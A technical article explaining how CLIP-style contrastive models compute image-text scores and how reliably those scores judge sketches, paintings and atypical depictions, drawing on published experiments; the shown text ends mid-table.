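# CLIP-style models as judges of unusual and stylised images

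## How a contrastive model scores a picture against a text

CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training) is a neural network, released by OpenAI in 2021, that takes an image and a text and returns a single number, which is higher the better they match. OpenAI presented it mainly as a way to sort pictures into categories. Search engines now also use the number to rank photographs, and developers of image generators use it to grade their output. Some projects use it as the reward in reinforcement learning, which is the number that training pushes a system to increase. CLIP is one of a family of contrastive image-text models that also includes Google's SigLIP.

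Using the score for grading or as a reward is more demanding than using it to sort pictures into cats and dogs, because it may require ranking a snapshot of a cat against an ink drawing of one. Whether the score can support that comparison depends on how the model computes it and on what the model was trained to contrast.

### Two encoders and a cosine

A contrastive model has two halves. An image encoder turns the pixels of a picture into a list of numbers, a vector, and a text encoder does the same for a text. In the original CLIP, which Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, describe, the image encoder is either a convolutional network or a Vision Transformer (a network that cuts the picture into patches and relates them to one another), and the text encoder is a transformer with 63 million parameters in its base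 size. A linear projection maps both outputs into one shared space, and the model then rescales every vector to length one. With $u_x$ for the vector of image $x$ and $v_p$ for the vector of text $p$, the similarity score is the cosine of the angle between them:

$$s(x,p) = \cos(u_x, v_p) = u_x \cdot v_p$$

*Is CLIP ideal?* (Kang, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines a CLIP-like model as a pair of functions that map images and texts to points on the same unit sphere. The text an image is scored against is called the prompt. The score is the cosine of the angle between the image's point and the prompt's point, and it depends on nothing else. It runs from −1 to 1 and reaches 1 only when the two points coincide.

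The two encoders exchange no information before that last multiplication. This saves computation, since one can compute the vectors of a million pictures once and test each new prompt with a million short multiplications. It also means that a single vector has to represent everything in the picture, including the subject, background, medium and any lettering.

### The two training losses

Radford and colleagues gathered 400 million image-text pairs from the internet by searching for text containing one of 500,000 queries, with at most 20,000 pairs per query. They first trained a network to write each picture's caption, but it learned slowly. Matching whole captions to pictures was far more efficient, so they trained CLIP that way.

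Each training step takes a batch of $N$ pairs; for CLIP, $N$ is 32,768. The encoders produce all $N^2$ cosines between the images and texts of the batch. Only $N$ of these belong to true pairs, and more than a billion belong to wrong ones. With $s_{ij}$ for the cosine between image $i$ and text $j$, the loss that training reduces is

$$L_{\text{CLIP}} = -\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\log\frac{e^{s_{ii}/\tau}}{\sum_{j} e^{s_{ij}/\tau}} + \log\frac{e^{s_{ii}/\tau}}{\sum_{j} e^{s_{ji}/\tau}}\right]$$

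The first fraction is a softmax, which turns the scores of one image with every text into shares that add up to one. The loss falls as the image's own caption takes a larger share. The second fraction does the same for one caption and every image, which is why the loss is called "symmetric". The temperature $\tau$ is learned and sets how strongly small differences between scores count. Radford and colleagues started it at 0.07 and capped the scale $1/\tau$ at 100 to keep training stable. The scale reached that cap, as *Mind the Gap* (Liang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) gives the final temperature as 1/100.

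SigLIP drops the shares. Zhai, Mustafa and colleagues (2023), in *Sigmoid Loss for Language Image Pre-Training*, treat each of the $N^2$ combinations as a separate yes-or-no question, whether this text belongs to this image:

$$L_{\text{SigLIP}} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\log\frac{1}{1+e^{-z_{ij}(t\,s_{ij}+b)}}$$

Here $z_{ij}$ is 1 for a true pair and −1 for any other, $t$ is a learned scale that corresponds to $1/\tau$, and $b$ is a learned bias. (The paper's formula and code give $b$ opposite signs; the version here follows the code.) A batch of modest size has 268 million wrong pairs and 16,000 true ones, and the bias compensates for this imbalance. Zhai and colleagues start $t$ at 10 and $b$ at −10, so a pair with a cosine of zero starts with a match probability of about 1 in 22,000, close to the real frequency of matches in such a batch.

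In principle, SigLIP can therefore give a probability for one picture and one text without comparing that text with others. For classification, though, as *BiCLIP* (2026) notes, people usually put SigLIP's scores for all candidate labels through a softmax, as with CLIP, and the bias then has no effect on the result.

### What training contrasts

Both losses train the model on comparisons within a batch, so the batch's contents matter. A query that reached the cap of 20,000 pairs supplied one in every 20,000 pairs in CLIP's collection, so a random batch of 32,768 holds, on average, between one and two pictures for that query. Queries overlap, and a poodle may appear under several of them, so the number of dogs per batch is higher. But even fifty dogs would leave more than 32,000 pictures of something else, so nearly all the comparisons set a picture against unrelated ones.

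The few contrasts between pictures of the same thing do not train the model to rank them, either. If a batch contains a photograph of a dog and an etching of a dog, the loss falls as each picture moves towards its own caption and away from the other's. Even if both captions suit both pictures, the loss still treats the crossed pairs as errors. Researchers call these pairs false negatives, and Zhai and colleagues concede that the assumption behind this treatment is "noisy and imperfect". Neither loss has a term for judging that both pictures show a dog but one shows it better.

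Zhai and colleagues removed most of the wrong pairs from each training batch and compared ways of choosing which to keep. Training on only the easiest wrong pairs failed completely, while training on only the hardest almost matched the quality of the full batch. Much of the learning from wrong pairs therefore comes from the close ones, so counting the unrelated pictures in a batch understates how much the model is trained to make fine distinctions, although these are still distinctions between captions.

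Theory makes the target of the training more precise. Uesaka, Suzuki and colleagues (2024), in *Weighted Point Set Embedding for Multimodal Contrastive Learning Toward Optimal Similarity Metric*, restate a known result about CLIP's loss: among all conceivable scoring functions $g$, the loss is lowest for

$$g^{*}(x,p) = \log\frac{P(x,p)}{P(x)\,P(p)} + \text{constant}$$

This quantity, the pointwise mutual information, expresses how much more often a picture and a text occur together than they would by chance. When two pictures are compared against the same text, $P(p)$ is the same for both, so the higher score goes to the picture that people are more likely to caption with that text. If people usually title an etching with its technique and century, they are unlikely to caption it "a dog", however well it shows one. Even a perfectly trained model would therefore give such an etching a lower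 score for that text. Actual models only approximate this ideal, as Uesaka and colleagues point out, because a cosine between two vectors cannot reproduce every pattern of co-occurrence. Training still moves them towards it, and so towards a score that depends more on how people caption pictures than on how well the pictures depict their subjects.

### What a score of 0.28 is worth

Take a photograph of a cat that has a cosine of 0.28 with the prompt "a cat" and 0.26 with "a dog". CLIP multiplies both by 100 before the softmax, which gives

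$$\frac{e^{28}}{e^{28}+e^{26}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-2}} \approx 0.88$$

and leaves 12% for the dog. At the temperature with which training began, the same two cosines would have split 57 to 43. The percentages also depend on the list of prompts. Add "a kitten" with a cosine of 0.28, and the share of "a cat" drops to 47%, although neither the photograph nor its cosine has changed.

A reward usually dispenses with the softmax and uses the cosine alone. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Symbolic Graphics Programming with Large Language Models*, who trained a language model to write programs that draw, rescaled the cosine to lie between 0 and 1:

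$$r = \frac{\cos(u_x,v_p)+1}{2}$$

The two cosines become 0.64 and 0.63, so a difference large enough to decide a classification now looks negligible. The formula also shrinks the gaps between models. On the benchmark of Chen and colleagues, the average CLIP score ranged from 0.184 for the weakest language model to 0.284 for the strongest, which the formula turns into 0.59 and 0.64.

Whether rescaling the cosines does harm depends on the training algorithm. Chen and colleagues use GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), which samples several drawings for one caption, subtracts the group's average reward from each reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. Adding a constant to all the rewards or halving them therefore doesn't change the result. But rescaling does matter when some programs fail to render, because the reward formula gives them zero. Suppose two drawings have raw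 cosines 0.02 apart, and the worse one scores 0.26 more than a failure. The ratio of those gaps is 13 to 1. After rescaling, the gaps are 0.01 and 0.63, and the ratio is 63 to 1. In a group with failures, the rescaled reward therefore mostly teaches the model to write valid code, and the difference between two valid drawings counts for less than it would with raw cosines.

A good match scores 0.28 on a scale that goes up to 1 because images and texts occupy separate regions of the shared space, which Liang and colleagues named the modality gap. In CLIP, the centre of the image vectors lies 0.82 from the centre of the text vectors, on a sphere of radius one. In *When Text and Images Don't Mix*, Goodge, Hooi and Ng (2024) found that cosines between small photographs and their correct labels cluster around 0.25, while the same labels have an average cosine of about 0.75 with a broad list of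 mostly unrelated labels. So the text "a cat" is much nearer to other texts, whatever they describe, than to a photograph of a cat. SigLIP also has a gap, according to *BiCLIP*.

Researchers disagree about what causes the modality gap. Liang and colleagues trace it to the random starting weights, which place each encoder's output in its own narrow cone, and argue that the loss then preserves the distance. Mager, Nassar and Hansen (2026), in *On the modality gap and the contrastive loss in multi-modal representation learning*, think the loss can also create the gap. They trained two image encoders on handwritten digits, starting from identical weights so that the two sets of vectors overlapped completely. At a temperature of 0.01, the sets separated almost at once. They attribute this to the encoders sharing no weights, which lets the model lower the denominator of the softmax by moving the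 sets apart. *Decipher the Modality Gap in Multimodal Contrastive Learning* (2025) lists other possible causes, including mismatched training pairs, and reports that attempts to narrow the gap after training can make a model perform worse.

A cosine of 0.28 is high or low only in relation to other image-text cosines from the same model, and it does not mean a 28% match.

### Image offset, prompt offset and interaction

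Which other cosines serve as the comparison makes a large difference. Choose a set of images and a set of prompts and put all their scores in a table. Every entry splits into three parts:

$$s(x,p) = \alpha(x) + \beta(p) + \gamma(x,p)$$

The prompt offset $\beta(p)$ is the average score of prompt $p$ over all the images. The image offset $\alpha(x)$ is the average score of image $x$ over all the prompts, minus the average of the whole table. The interaction $\gamma(x,p)$ is what remains of the score after subtracting both offsets, and it is specific to this image with this prompt. Any table of numbers can be split this way, so the split is not an empirical finding, and its values depend on which images and prompts are included. It is useful because it shows which parts of the score matter in each use.

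In classification, several prompts compete for one image. The difference between two of their scores is

$$s(x,p_1)-s(x,p_2) = \beta(p_1)-\beta(p_2)+\gamma(x,p_1)-\gamma(x,p_2)$$

and the image offset has gone. *OODBench* (2026) makes the same observation in its own derivation: a term that depends only on the image cannot alter the ranking of captions for that image. When several images compete for one prompt, as they do in a reward or a grade, the difference is

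$$s(x_1,p)-s(x_2,p) = \alpha(x_1)-\alpha(x_2)+\gamma(x_1,p)-\gamma(x_2,p)$$

Comparing different pictures under the same caption cancels the prompt offset but leaves each picture's own offset. Subtracting the group average in GRPO has the same effect, because all drawings in a group share a caption. A fixed threshold, such as accepting any picture that scores above 0.27 whatever the prompt, cancels neither offset.

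Extend the cat example with an ink drawing of a cat that has invented scores of 0.24 and 0.20:

| | "a cat" | "a dog" | Image offset | Softmax share of "a cat" | Rescaled reward for "a cat" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph | 0.28 | 0.26 | +0.025 | 88% | 0.64 |
| Ink drawing | 0.24 | 0.20 | −0.025 | 98% | 0.62 |
| Prompt offset | 0.26 | 0.23 | | | |

The model classifies the drawing with more confidence than the photograph, but gives the photograph a higher score when used as a reward. High accuracy at classifying drawings would therefore not be evidence that the score rewards them fairly. The numbers here show only that the two results can occur together, and how real sketches and paintings score has to be measured.

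Image offsets of some size do exist in CLIP. Goodge and colleagues studied anomaly detection, where many images are compared with the same label to find those that don't belong to a known class. They also computed each image's average cosine with a dictionary of 1,850 labels. Images from outside the class tended to be mistaken for members if their average was high, and members tended to be mistaken for outsiders if their average was low. These errors remain even though training reduces such offsets to a degree. The second half of CLIP's loss ranks all the images in a batch for each caption, so an image that scored high with every caption would worsen thousands of those rankings.

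Apart from a constant, the image offset is the dot product of the image's vector and the average prompt vector. In *The Double-Ellipsoid Geometry of CLIP*, Levi and Gilboa (2024) study a similar quantity called conformity, which is the average cosine similarity between an item and all others of its kind (images with images, or texts with texts). Frequent concepts lie closer than rare ones to the average vector of their kind. This only hints that unusual pictures have lower offsets, because conformity does not compare images with texts.

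### Unusual pictures, salience and distinctness

A non-prototypical depiction is a picture unlike those that usually accompany its concept's name. It can differ in style, such as a charcoal sketch of a robin for the prompt "a bird". It can show an unusual member of the category, such as a penguin. It can also show an ordinary object with an odd attribute or setting, such as a blue banana or a cow on a beach. Kang and colleagues illustrate the attribute case with the colour red, which is characteristic of an apple, neutral for a car and unlikely for a raccoon. They add that the representative image of a concept includes its typical attributes even when no one names them. The prompt "an apple" may therefore favour a red one.

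The concept of typicality comes from the psychology of categories. In the 1970s Eleanor Rosch asked people to rate how well various things exemplified their category. Among birds, robins rated near the top and penguins near the bottom, though nobody doubted that a penguin is a bird. People were also quicker to confirm that a robin is a bird than that a penguin is. Rosch and Carolyn Mervis explained the ratings by family resemblance: a typical member shares many features with the rest of its category and few with neighbouring categories. Typicality in this sense is a human judgement and can differ from frequency. Chickens, for example, are among the most common birds but are rated as poor examples. A contrastive model learns from pictures and captions as they occur on the web, so its scores may not measure typicality even where they agree with human ratings.

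Two other properties affect a score without making a depiction unusual. The first is salience, which is how strongly one part of a picture stands out through its size, position, contrast or legible writing. Salience matters because the model has to fit the whole picture into one vector.

A prompt's semantic distinctness is how far its concept's text vector lies from those of the concepts it could be confused with. For any image, the difference between its scores against two prompts is $u_x\cdot(v_{p_1}-v_{p_2})$. Because $u_x$ has length one, this difference cannot exceed the distance between the two text vectors, $\sqrt{2-2\cos(v_{p_1},v_{p_2})}$. The maximum is 0.71 when the prompts have a cosine of 0.75, 0.32 at a cosine of 0.95, and 0.14 at 0.99.

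## Sketches, paintings and other stylised depictions

Researchers have measured style more than any other way in which a depiction can be non-prototypical, and they nearly always measure it by classification. The model scores a drawing against a list of class names, and the answer counts as correct if the right name scores highest. Radford and colleagues call this zero-shot classification when the model has had no training on that list.

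### Accuracy on drawings since 2021

Two test sets have become standard. ImageNet-Sketch has about 50 black-and-white drawings for each of the 1,000 classes in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. ImageNet-R (for "renditions") covers 200 of those classes in paintings, cartoons, embroidery, sculptures, toys and other media.

When OpenAI released CLIP in 2021, it compared the model with ResNet-101, a network trained on ImageNet photographs. ResNet-101 correctly classified 76.2% of new ImageNet photographs, but only 37.7% of the stylised images in ImageNet-R and 25.2% of those in ImageNet-Sketch. The best CLIP model had the same accuracy on the photographs, but reached 88.9% on ImageNet-R and 60.2% on ImageNet-Sketch. Many researchers concluded that CLIP could recognise objects in styles far from anything it had trained on.

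Newer encoders do better. *Perception Encoder* (Bolya, Huang and colleagues, 2025) compares Meta's contrastive model of that name with Google's SigLIP and SigLIP 2. Some of the results for Google's models come from the paper's own tests. The table gives accuracies in per cent, with OpenAI's 2021 result in the first row.

| Encoder | ImageNet photographs | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-Sketch |
|---|---|---|---|
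| CLIP, best model of 2021 | 76.2 | 88.9 | 60.2 |
| SigLIP, base size | 76.2 | 90.2 | 67.9 |
| SigLIP 2, base size | 78.2 | 91.7 | 68.9 |
| Perception Encoder, base size | 78.4 | 88.7 | 66.1 |
| SigLIP 2, largest | 85.0 | 96.6 | 77.4 |
| Perception Encoder, largest | 85.4 | 96.5 | 76.5 |

The base-size SigLIP is much smaller than the 2021 CLIP, but it is equally accurate on photographs and almost 8 points more accurate on sketches. The photographs and sketches cover the same 1,000 classes, so the two accuracies are directly comparable. Accuracy is 16 points lower on sketches than on photographs for CLIP, and under 8 points lower for the largest SigLIP 2. Scores on ImageNet-R are higher partly because the model chooses from only a fifth as many class names.

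The best scores have risen slowly, however. CoCa, a proprietary Google model, had already reached 96.5% on ImageNet-R and 77.6% on ImageNet-Sketch in 2022. Some of the remaining errors may be unavoidable, since ImageNet distinguishes more than a hundred dog breeds and a line drawing without colour may not have enough detail to tell them apart.

Some of the gains come from training methods rather than more data. *SigLIP 2* (2025) attributes its small models' especially large improvement on photographs to distillation, in which a small model learns to imitate a larger one. Bolya and colleagues changed their training method step by step on a fixed set of 2.3 billion pairs. Doubling the batch from 32,000 to 64,000 pairs raised accuracy on ImageNet photographs by 0.6 points and average accuracy over six test sets by 1.1. A final stage of training at higher resolution added 0.5 and 1.4 points respectively.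 The six sets include both stylised sets, ImageNet itself and photographs of objects in odd positions, so the average does not show the effect on drawings alone.

### Drawings in the training data

The 2021 comparison was confounded because ResNet-101 had learned from photographs, while CLIP had learned from web images, which include many drawings. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024) examines how much of CLIP's success this difference explains.

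They started with LAION-400M, a public collection of image-text pairs from the web, and removed near-duplicates, which left about 200 million pairs. They labelled 19,000 random images by hand, mainly according to texture. Photographs and realistic renders that keep fine texture counted as natural. Sketches, paintings and graphics with flat or simplified texture counted as renditions. Collages and pictures consisting mostly of text were labelled ambiguous. Classifiers trained on 13,000 of these labels then sorted the whole collection.

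The classifiers labelled 7.9% of the collection, or 16 million images, as renditions at a strict setting, and 13.9% at the default setting. At the strict setting, 98% of the images they labelled as renditions in a validation set were renditions. Renditions made up between 0.4% and 1.2% of ImageNet's training images. Training on LAION therefore exposes a model to millions of drawings, so testing it on drawings does not measure how it handles an unfamiliar style.

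Mayilvahanan and colleagues then trained CLIP models from scratch on sets of 57 million images that differed in content. Some test sets of photographs contained stylised images and vice versa, so the researchers removed the misplaced images. The accuracies below are averages over five photographic and seven stylised test sets, all cleaned in this way.

| 57 million training images | Photographs | Renditions |
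|---|---|---|
| Natural images only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| Random sample of the web collection | 37.0% | 39.6% |
| Natural images, with 13 million replaced by renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |

When renditions are removed from the training data, accuracy on renditions falls by more than half, while accuracy on photographs rises slightly. Selecting only natural images also removed the ambiguous ones, which make up 64% of the collection at the strict setting, and their absence might have caused the drop. The third model rules this out, because it was also trained without ambiguous images and its accuracy on renditions matched that of the model trained on the random sample.

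The size of the loss hardly changed between training sets of 4 million and 57 million images, so Mayilvahanan and colleagues expect a similar loss at larger scales. That is an extrapolation, since OpenAI's training set was seven times as large as their largest.

Their result also changes how to interpret an earlier experiment. In 2023, some of the same researchers removed the training images most similar to those in the test sets, and CLIP still recognised sketches well. This looked like evidence that CLIP generalises beyond what it has seen. But the new classifiers showed that at least 6.4% of the pruned data, around 11 million images, were still renditions. CLIP can recognise a drawing without having seen a near-identical one, but it does much worse if its training data contains no drawings.

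Training on photographs helps somewhat with recognising renditions, though training on renditions is more efficient. An accuracy of 17.8% is well above chance, and models that had trained on more photographs needed far fewer renditions to reach a given accuracy on them. The paper is inconsistent about the best ratio of natural images to renditions. Its text recommends one to three natural images per rendition, but a figure caption gives the reverse. A one-to-one ratio falls within both ranges.

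### When the model has seen only some subjects in a style

In most real cases, a model has seen a style applied to some subjects but rarely or never to others. The web, for example, has many sketches of cats but few of traffic lights. In *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2025) asked whether a model trained on photographs of cats and dogs, but sketches only of cats, can recognise a sketch of a dog.

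They trained CLIP models from scratch on data whose styles they controlled. The base was ImageNet-Captions, which pairs ImageNet photographs with their original titles, tags and descriptions. The other styles came from DomainNet, which covers 345 classes in six styles: photographs, paintings, sketches, clipart, infographics and "quickdraw", the doodles that players of a Google game make in under 20 seconds.

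Kempf and colleagues held out fifteen classes: aircraft carrier, axe, banana, barn, bed, candle, lion, mountain, necklace, penguin, pizza, saxophone, television, tractor and traffic light. Every training mixture included photographs of these classes. To test a model on sketches, they showed it sketches of the fifteen classes and had it choose among all 345 class names. They did the same for every other style, and kept the training sets for a given test style similar in size.

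Kempf and colleagues trained models on four mixtures. For a test on sketches, the first mixture contained only photographs. The second added all the other styles except sketches. The third contained photographs and sketches of the remaining 330 classes. The fourth contained photographs, the other styles, and sketches of the 330 classes. To get an upper bound, they also trained models on data that included the fifteen classes in the test style. The table shows percentage accuracy on the fifteen classes, averaged over three runs.

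| Training data | Clipart | Infographic | Painting | Quickdraw | Sketch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs only | 20.3 | 11.8 | 34.1 | 0.8 | 19.5 |
| Photographs and other styles, without the test style | 27.4 | 13.6 | 33.8 | 4.8 | 30.1 |
| Photographs and 330 classes in the test style | 17.1 | 10.8 | 31.4 | 2.0 | 19.2 |
| Photographs, other styles and 330 classes in the test style | 27.6 | 12.7 | 34.6 | 1.7 | 28.1 |
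| The same, with the fifteen classes in the test style too | 36.6 | 18.8 | 41.8 | 51.5 | 44.3 |

Adding styles other than sketches to the training data raised accuracy on sketches from 19.5% to 30.1%. Clipart and paintings helped most with sketches, and sketches helped most with clipart, while infographics and doodles did little or slightly lowered accuracy. Adding other styles made no difference to accuracy on paintings. Kempf and colleagues note that paintings often have about as much detail as photographs, which may be why training on photographs alone works relatively well for paintings.

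Surprisingly, adding sketches of 330 other classes to the training data does not help with the fifteen. Accuracy falls from 19.5% to 19.2% when the sketches are added to photographs alone, and from 30.1% to 28.1% when the other styles are also present. Kempf and colleagues suspected that the model was learning a shortcut. Every training sketch comes with the name of one of the 330 classes, so the model can learn that a line drawing always belongs to one of them. All 330 are also possible answers at test time, so the model would tend to choose one of them for a sketch of a lion.

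This fits the theory of the loss, in which the ideal score reflects how often a picture and a text occur together. In these mixtures the word "lion" never accompanies a sketch, so a model that fits its training data closely would be expected to give that word a low score for any sketch, whatever animal it shows.

To test the idea, Kempf and colleagues replaced the sketches of the 330 classes with sketches from ImageNet-Sketch whose subjects do not appear among the 345 names. The model still learned what sketches look like, but no longer learned to connect them with wrong answers on the list. Accuracy rose from 19.2% to 27.1% with photographs alone, and from 28.1% to 36.9% with the other styles, not far below the 44.3% of a model that had seen the fifteen classes as sketches. The overlap between the sketched subjects and the candidate answers had therefore caused the harm. Nobody can rule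 out such overlap for a model trained on the web and used with arbitrary prompts.

The harm is small, and part of it does not appear in every setting. Kempf and colleagues repeated the sketch experiment with two other image encoders, two larger base datasets and SigLIP's loss. In each variant, photographs plus 330 sketched classes did worse than photographs alone, though in one the difference was only a tenth of a point. But when the other styles were present too, adding the sketched classes made results worse in some variants and slightly better in others. With CC12M, the largest base dataset, the result was 51.7% with the sketched classes and 51.2% without them. Kempf and colleagues attribute this to the many sketches and clipart images that CC12M already contains. In all the variants, seeing a style with some subjects helped with other subjects less than one would expect.

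### Why doodles fail

Quickdraw is the extreme case. The model trained on all the other styles and on doodles of 330 classes recognised only 1.7% of doodles from the held-out classes, but 50.7% of doodles from classes it had seen as doodles in training. Doodles are evidently clear enough to classify, but the model could not apply what it had learned about them to new subjects.

Kempf and colleagues first suspected that their captions caused the low accuracy on unseen classes. DomainNet has no captions, so they had written their own from templates, and half of these named the style, as in "a doodle of a cat". Doodles look so unlike the other pictures that matching them to the word "doodle" might be easier for the model than placing them near other pictures of cats. The doodles' vectors did form a separate cluster. When the researchers trained a model with only neutral captions, using "image"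 or "picture" for every style, the separation disappeared, but accuracy on unseen classes fell to 0.7%.

They next examined how the encoder computes its vectors. For each class in each style, they estimated how much each neuron contributes to the model's prediction, kept the most influential neurons and traced the strongest connections between them. This gave them a circuit, a small graph of the parts of the network that most influence the prediction. They then compared circuits for the same class across styles, such as doodles of dogs and clipart of dogs. On a similarity measure covering both neurons and connections, the quickdraw doodles scored 0.218, against 0.268 for the other styles. Quickdraw's representations in the encoder's middle layers also differed more.

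Their explanation is that the model learned a partly separate route for doodles. That route can work for every class it was trained on and still fail on a doodle of a lion, because what the model learned about lions from photographs and paintings lies on another route. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a vector down into a few interpretable features, to compare the most important features of the same class in different styles. For the styles that did generalise, adding other styles to the training data raised the share of features in common, by 7.1 percentage points for clipart and 4.1 for sketches.

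This evidence is correlational. The difference between 0.218 and 0.268 is modest, and Kempf and colleagues did not test whether accuracy recovers when the model is forced to share more of its circuitry. The experiment with neutral captions shows more conclusively that the model can still get the subjects of doodles wrong when their vectors lie in the same region as those of photographs. A plot in which drawings and photographs overlap is therefore weak evidence that a model understands the drawings.

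### Sketches made in four seconds

Sketches also vary in detail, and when there is too little, people cannot recognise them either. *SEVA* (Mukherjee, Huey and colleagues, 2023) studied both the variation in detail and its effect on recognition. Its 5,563 participants drew objects from 128 categories, such as lions, banjos and cars, with a limit of 4, 8, 16 or 32 seconds. Each participant saw a photograph of the object as a reminder, and was told to make the category recognisable and leave out backgrounds and text. The collection has about 90,000 sketches.

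Another group of people then tried to name a sample of 8,192 sketches, choosing from 1,854 labels.

| Drawing time | People's accuracy | Semantic neighbour preference |
|---|---|---|
| 4 seconds | 3.1% | 0.63 |
| 8 seconds | 8.2% | 0.70 |
| 16 seconds | 13.9% | 0.75 |
| 32 seconds | 19.9% | 0.79 |

An answer had to match the label exactly, so near misses counted as errors, which helps explain the very low accuracies. The second column measures how closely the wrong answers relate to the right one. A value of 0.5 means that related and unrelated labels are equally common, and higher values mean that people tended to choose something similar. Even with four-second sketches, people's wrong answers tended to be related objects, and this tendency grew with drawing time.

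Mukherjee and colleagues tested 17 vision models on the same sketches. Like people, the models became more accurate and less scattered in their answers as sketches gained detail. CLIP was among the most accurate and among the closest to people's pattern of answers, but every model remained well short of the agreement between people. The models' accuracies are not comparable with the human ones, because the models had to choose among 128 labels in practice. Instead of using prompts, Mukherjee and colleagues trained a linear classifier on the output of each model's last block, using labelled sketches. This shows how much information about the subject the image encoder retains from a sketch, but not whether cosine similarity with a text would recover it.

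The human results show that a low similarity score, when used as a grade, is not always a mistake. If people mistake a lion drawn in four seconds for a dog about as often as they recognise it, a middling score for "a lion" is reasonable. If the model penalised style, it would give low scores to drawings that people recognise easily.

The same study included drawings by CLIPasso, a program that adjusts a fixed number of strokes until CLIP's internal representation of the drawing resembles that of a photograph. People recognised these drawings about as well as human sketches of the same objects at a comparable level of detail. But the labels people chose for CLIPasso's drawings differed most from those they chose for human sketches when the drawings had few strokes. A sparse drawing can therefore be close to a photograph in CLIP's representation and still suggest something different to people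 than a human sketch would.

### A correct label and a high score

These classification accuracies don't show whether a drawing scores as high as a photograph of the same thing. An image offset shifts all of a picture's scores equally, so it doesn't affect which label scores highest, but it does change the reward.

The usual test procedure differs from a reward in its prompts too. Kempf and colleagues, like Radford and colleagues, do not score a picture against one text per class. They fill a set of templates with the class name, among them templates for paintings and sketches, and average the resulting text vectors. With $T$ for the set of templates and $v_{t(c)}$ for the text vector of template $t$ filled with class $c$, the vector for the class is

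$$w_c = \frac{\bar v_c}{\lVert \bar v_c \rVert}, \qquad \bar v_c = \frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{t\in T} v_{t(c)}$$

A picture's cosine with $w_c$ is the average of its cosines with the individual prompts, divided by a number that is the same for every picture. A sketch of a lion is therefore scored partly on its similarity to "a sketch of a lion". A reward that uses only the prompt "a lion" doesn't include that comparison, and a prompt that describes a photo may lower the sketch's score.

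In *Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?*, Teterwak, Saito and colleagues (2024) come closest to measuring raw scores directly, although they were testing whether the cosine between a picture and its true label predicts how well a model will classify the picture after further training. They computed this cosine for five collections of images using an open version of CLIP trained on LAION-400M, with label text such as "A photo of a" followed by the class name. They discarded scores below 0.15, where many of the labels were wrong, and above 0.4, where the picture often contained the class name in writing, then split the rest at 0.21.

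Three of the collections mix photographs with drawings and paintings. The table gives zero-shot accuracy before any further training.

| Collection | Number of classes | Cosine above 0.21 | Cosine below 0.21 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PACS | 7 | 98.5% | 81.4% |
| OfficeHome | 65 | 88.9% | 48.1% |
| DomainNet | 345 | 74.9% | 26.3% |

In PACS, the model still classifies four out of five low-scoring pictures correctly. The dataset has only seven classes, among them guitars, giraffes and houses, so a weak match with the right name is usually still the best match on the list. A picture can therefore have a low raw score and still be labelled correctly, as in the invented example of the ink drawing of a cat. In DomainNet, where the list is fifty times as long and more names compete with the right one, a low score goes with an error much more often.

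These figures do not separate drawings from photographs. Pictures can also score low for other reasons, such as a small object in a large scene. Teterwak and colleagues found that object size correlated with the cosine in four of the five collections. They also report that most of DomainNet's clipart falls above the threshold, and suggest that this is because clipart is so common on the web. If that is right, being a drawing does not lower every picture's score by the same amount, and styles that are rare on the web should score lower than common ones.

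The captions of the training pictures probably matter as well. In Kempf and colleagues' experiment, doodles formed their own cluster when half the captions named the style, and merged with the other pictures when none did. Web captions often name an artwork's medium, so pictures in a style that people usually mention may end up further from a plain prompt than pictures in a style they don't. Kempf and colleagues did not report the cosine similarities that would confirm this.

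CLIP scores also differ considerably between kinds of drawing. *DiffSketcher* (2023) presents a system that turns captions into line drawings. It reports an average CLIP cosine between drawing and caption of 0.349 for its own sketches, 0.328 for outlines traced by Canny, a standard edge-detection algorithm, and 0.308 for CLIPasso's sketches. The spread of 0.04 is twice the gap that gave the photographed cat an 88% share against "a dog". Part of it may reflect how much of the caption each drawing shows. Human judgements could help to separate content from style, but they agree only moderately with CLIP scores for art. *Does CLIP perceive art the same way we do?* (2025) found correlations of around 0.4 between the scores and people's ratings of how well generated pictures followed their prompts.

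To test directly whether CLIP-style models penalise drawings, one could take photographs and drawings of the same objects, keep only the drawings that people recognise easily, and score both against prompts that do not mention a medium. SEVA could provide the images, because it links each sketch to the photograph its drawer saw. A penalty would matter little when a reward compares line drawings only with other line drawings of the same subject, as with many programs that produce vector graphics, because it would affect them all equally. If a system can choose its own style, the penalty would matter a good deal, because training would push the system towards the highest-scoring style even if people recognised the subject equally well in every style.

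## Unusual members, colours and combinations

A photograph in an ordinary style can still be a non-prototypical depiction. It may show a penguin for the prompt "a bird", or a blue banana, or a snowplough in a desert. One might expect such pictures to score low simply because they are rare, but the theory of CLIP's loss gives a different reason. Because $P(x,p)=P(p\mid x)\,P(x)$, the ideal score that Uesaka and colleagues restate is the same as

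$$g^{*}(x,p) = \log\frac{P(p\mid x)}{P(p)} + \text{constant}$$

and the frequency of the picture, $P(x)$, has cancelled out. What remains, for a given prompt, is how often people caption such a picture with its words. Most people who post a photograph of a penguin presumably write "penguin" rather than "bird", which makes the ideal score for "a bird" low. But people call a robin a robin, too, so theory alone cannot tell us whether typical members of a category score higher than atypical ones.

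### Human typicality and CLIP scores

The most direct measurement comes from Vemuri, Shah and Varma (2024), in *How Well Do Deep Learning Models Capture Human Concepts?* They used existing data in which 250 people had 30 seconds per category to write down as many members as they could. A member's typicality is the share of people who named it. The researchers chose 27 categories whose members are easy to picture, such as birds, kitchen utensils and trees. They collected at least 20 pictures of each member from Google image search, and in most categories they made the background plain white.

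They then used CLIP to rank the members of each category in four ways and compared each ranking with the human one using Spearman's correlation, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and 0 when they are unrelated.

| How CLIP ranks the members | Mean correlation with people | Standard deviation across categories |
|---|---|---|
| Text vector of the member's name against that of the category's name | 0.412 | 0.164 |
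| Average image vector of the member against that of the whole category | 0.265 | 0.169 |
| The two sets of vectors joined together | 0.413 | 0.164 |
| Images of the member against the category's name | 0.095 | 0.174 |

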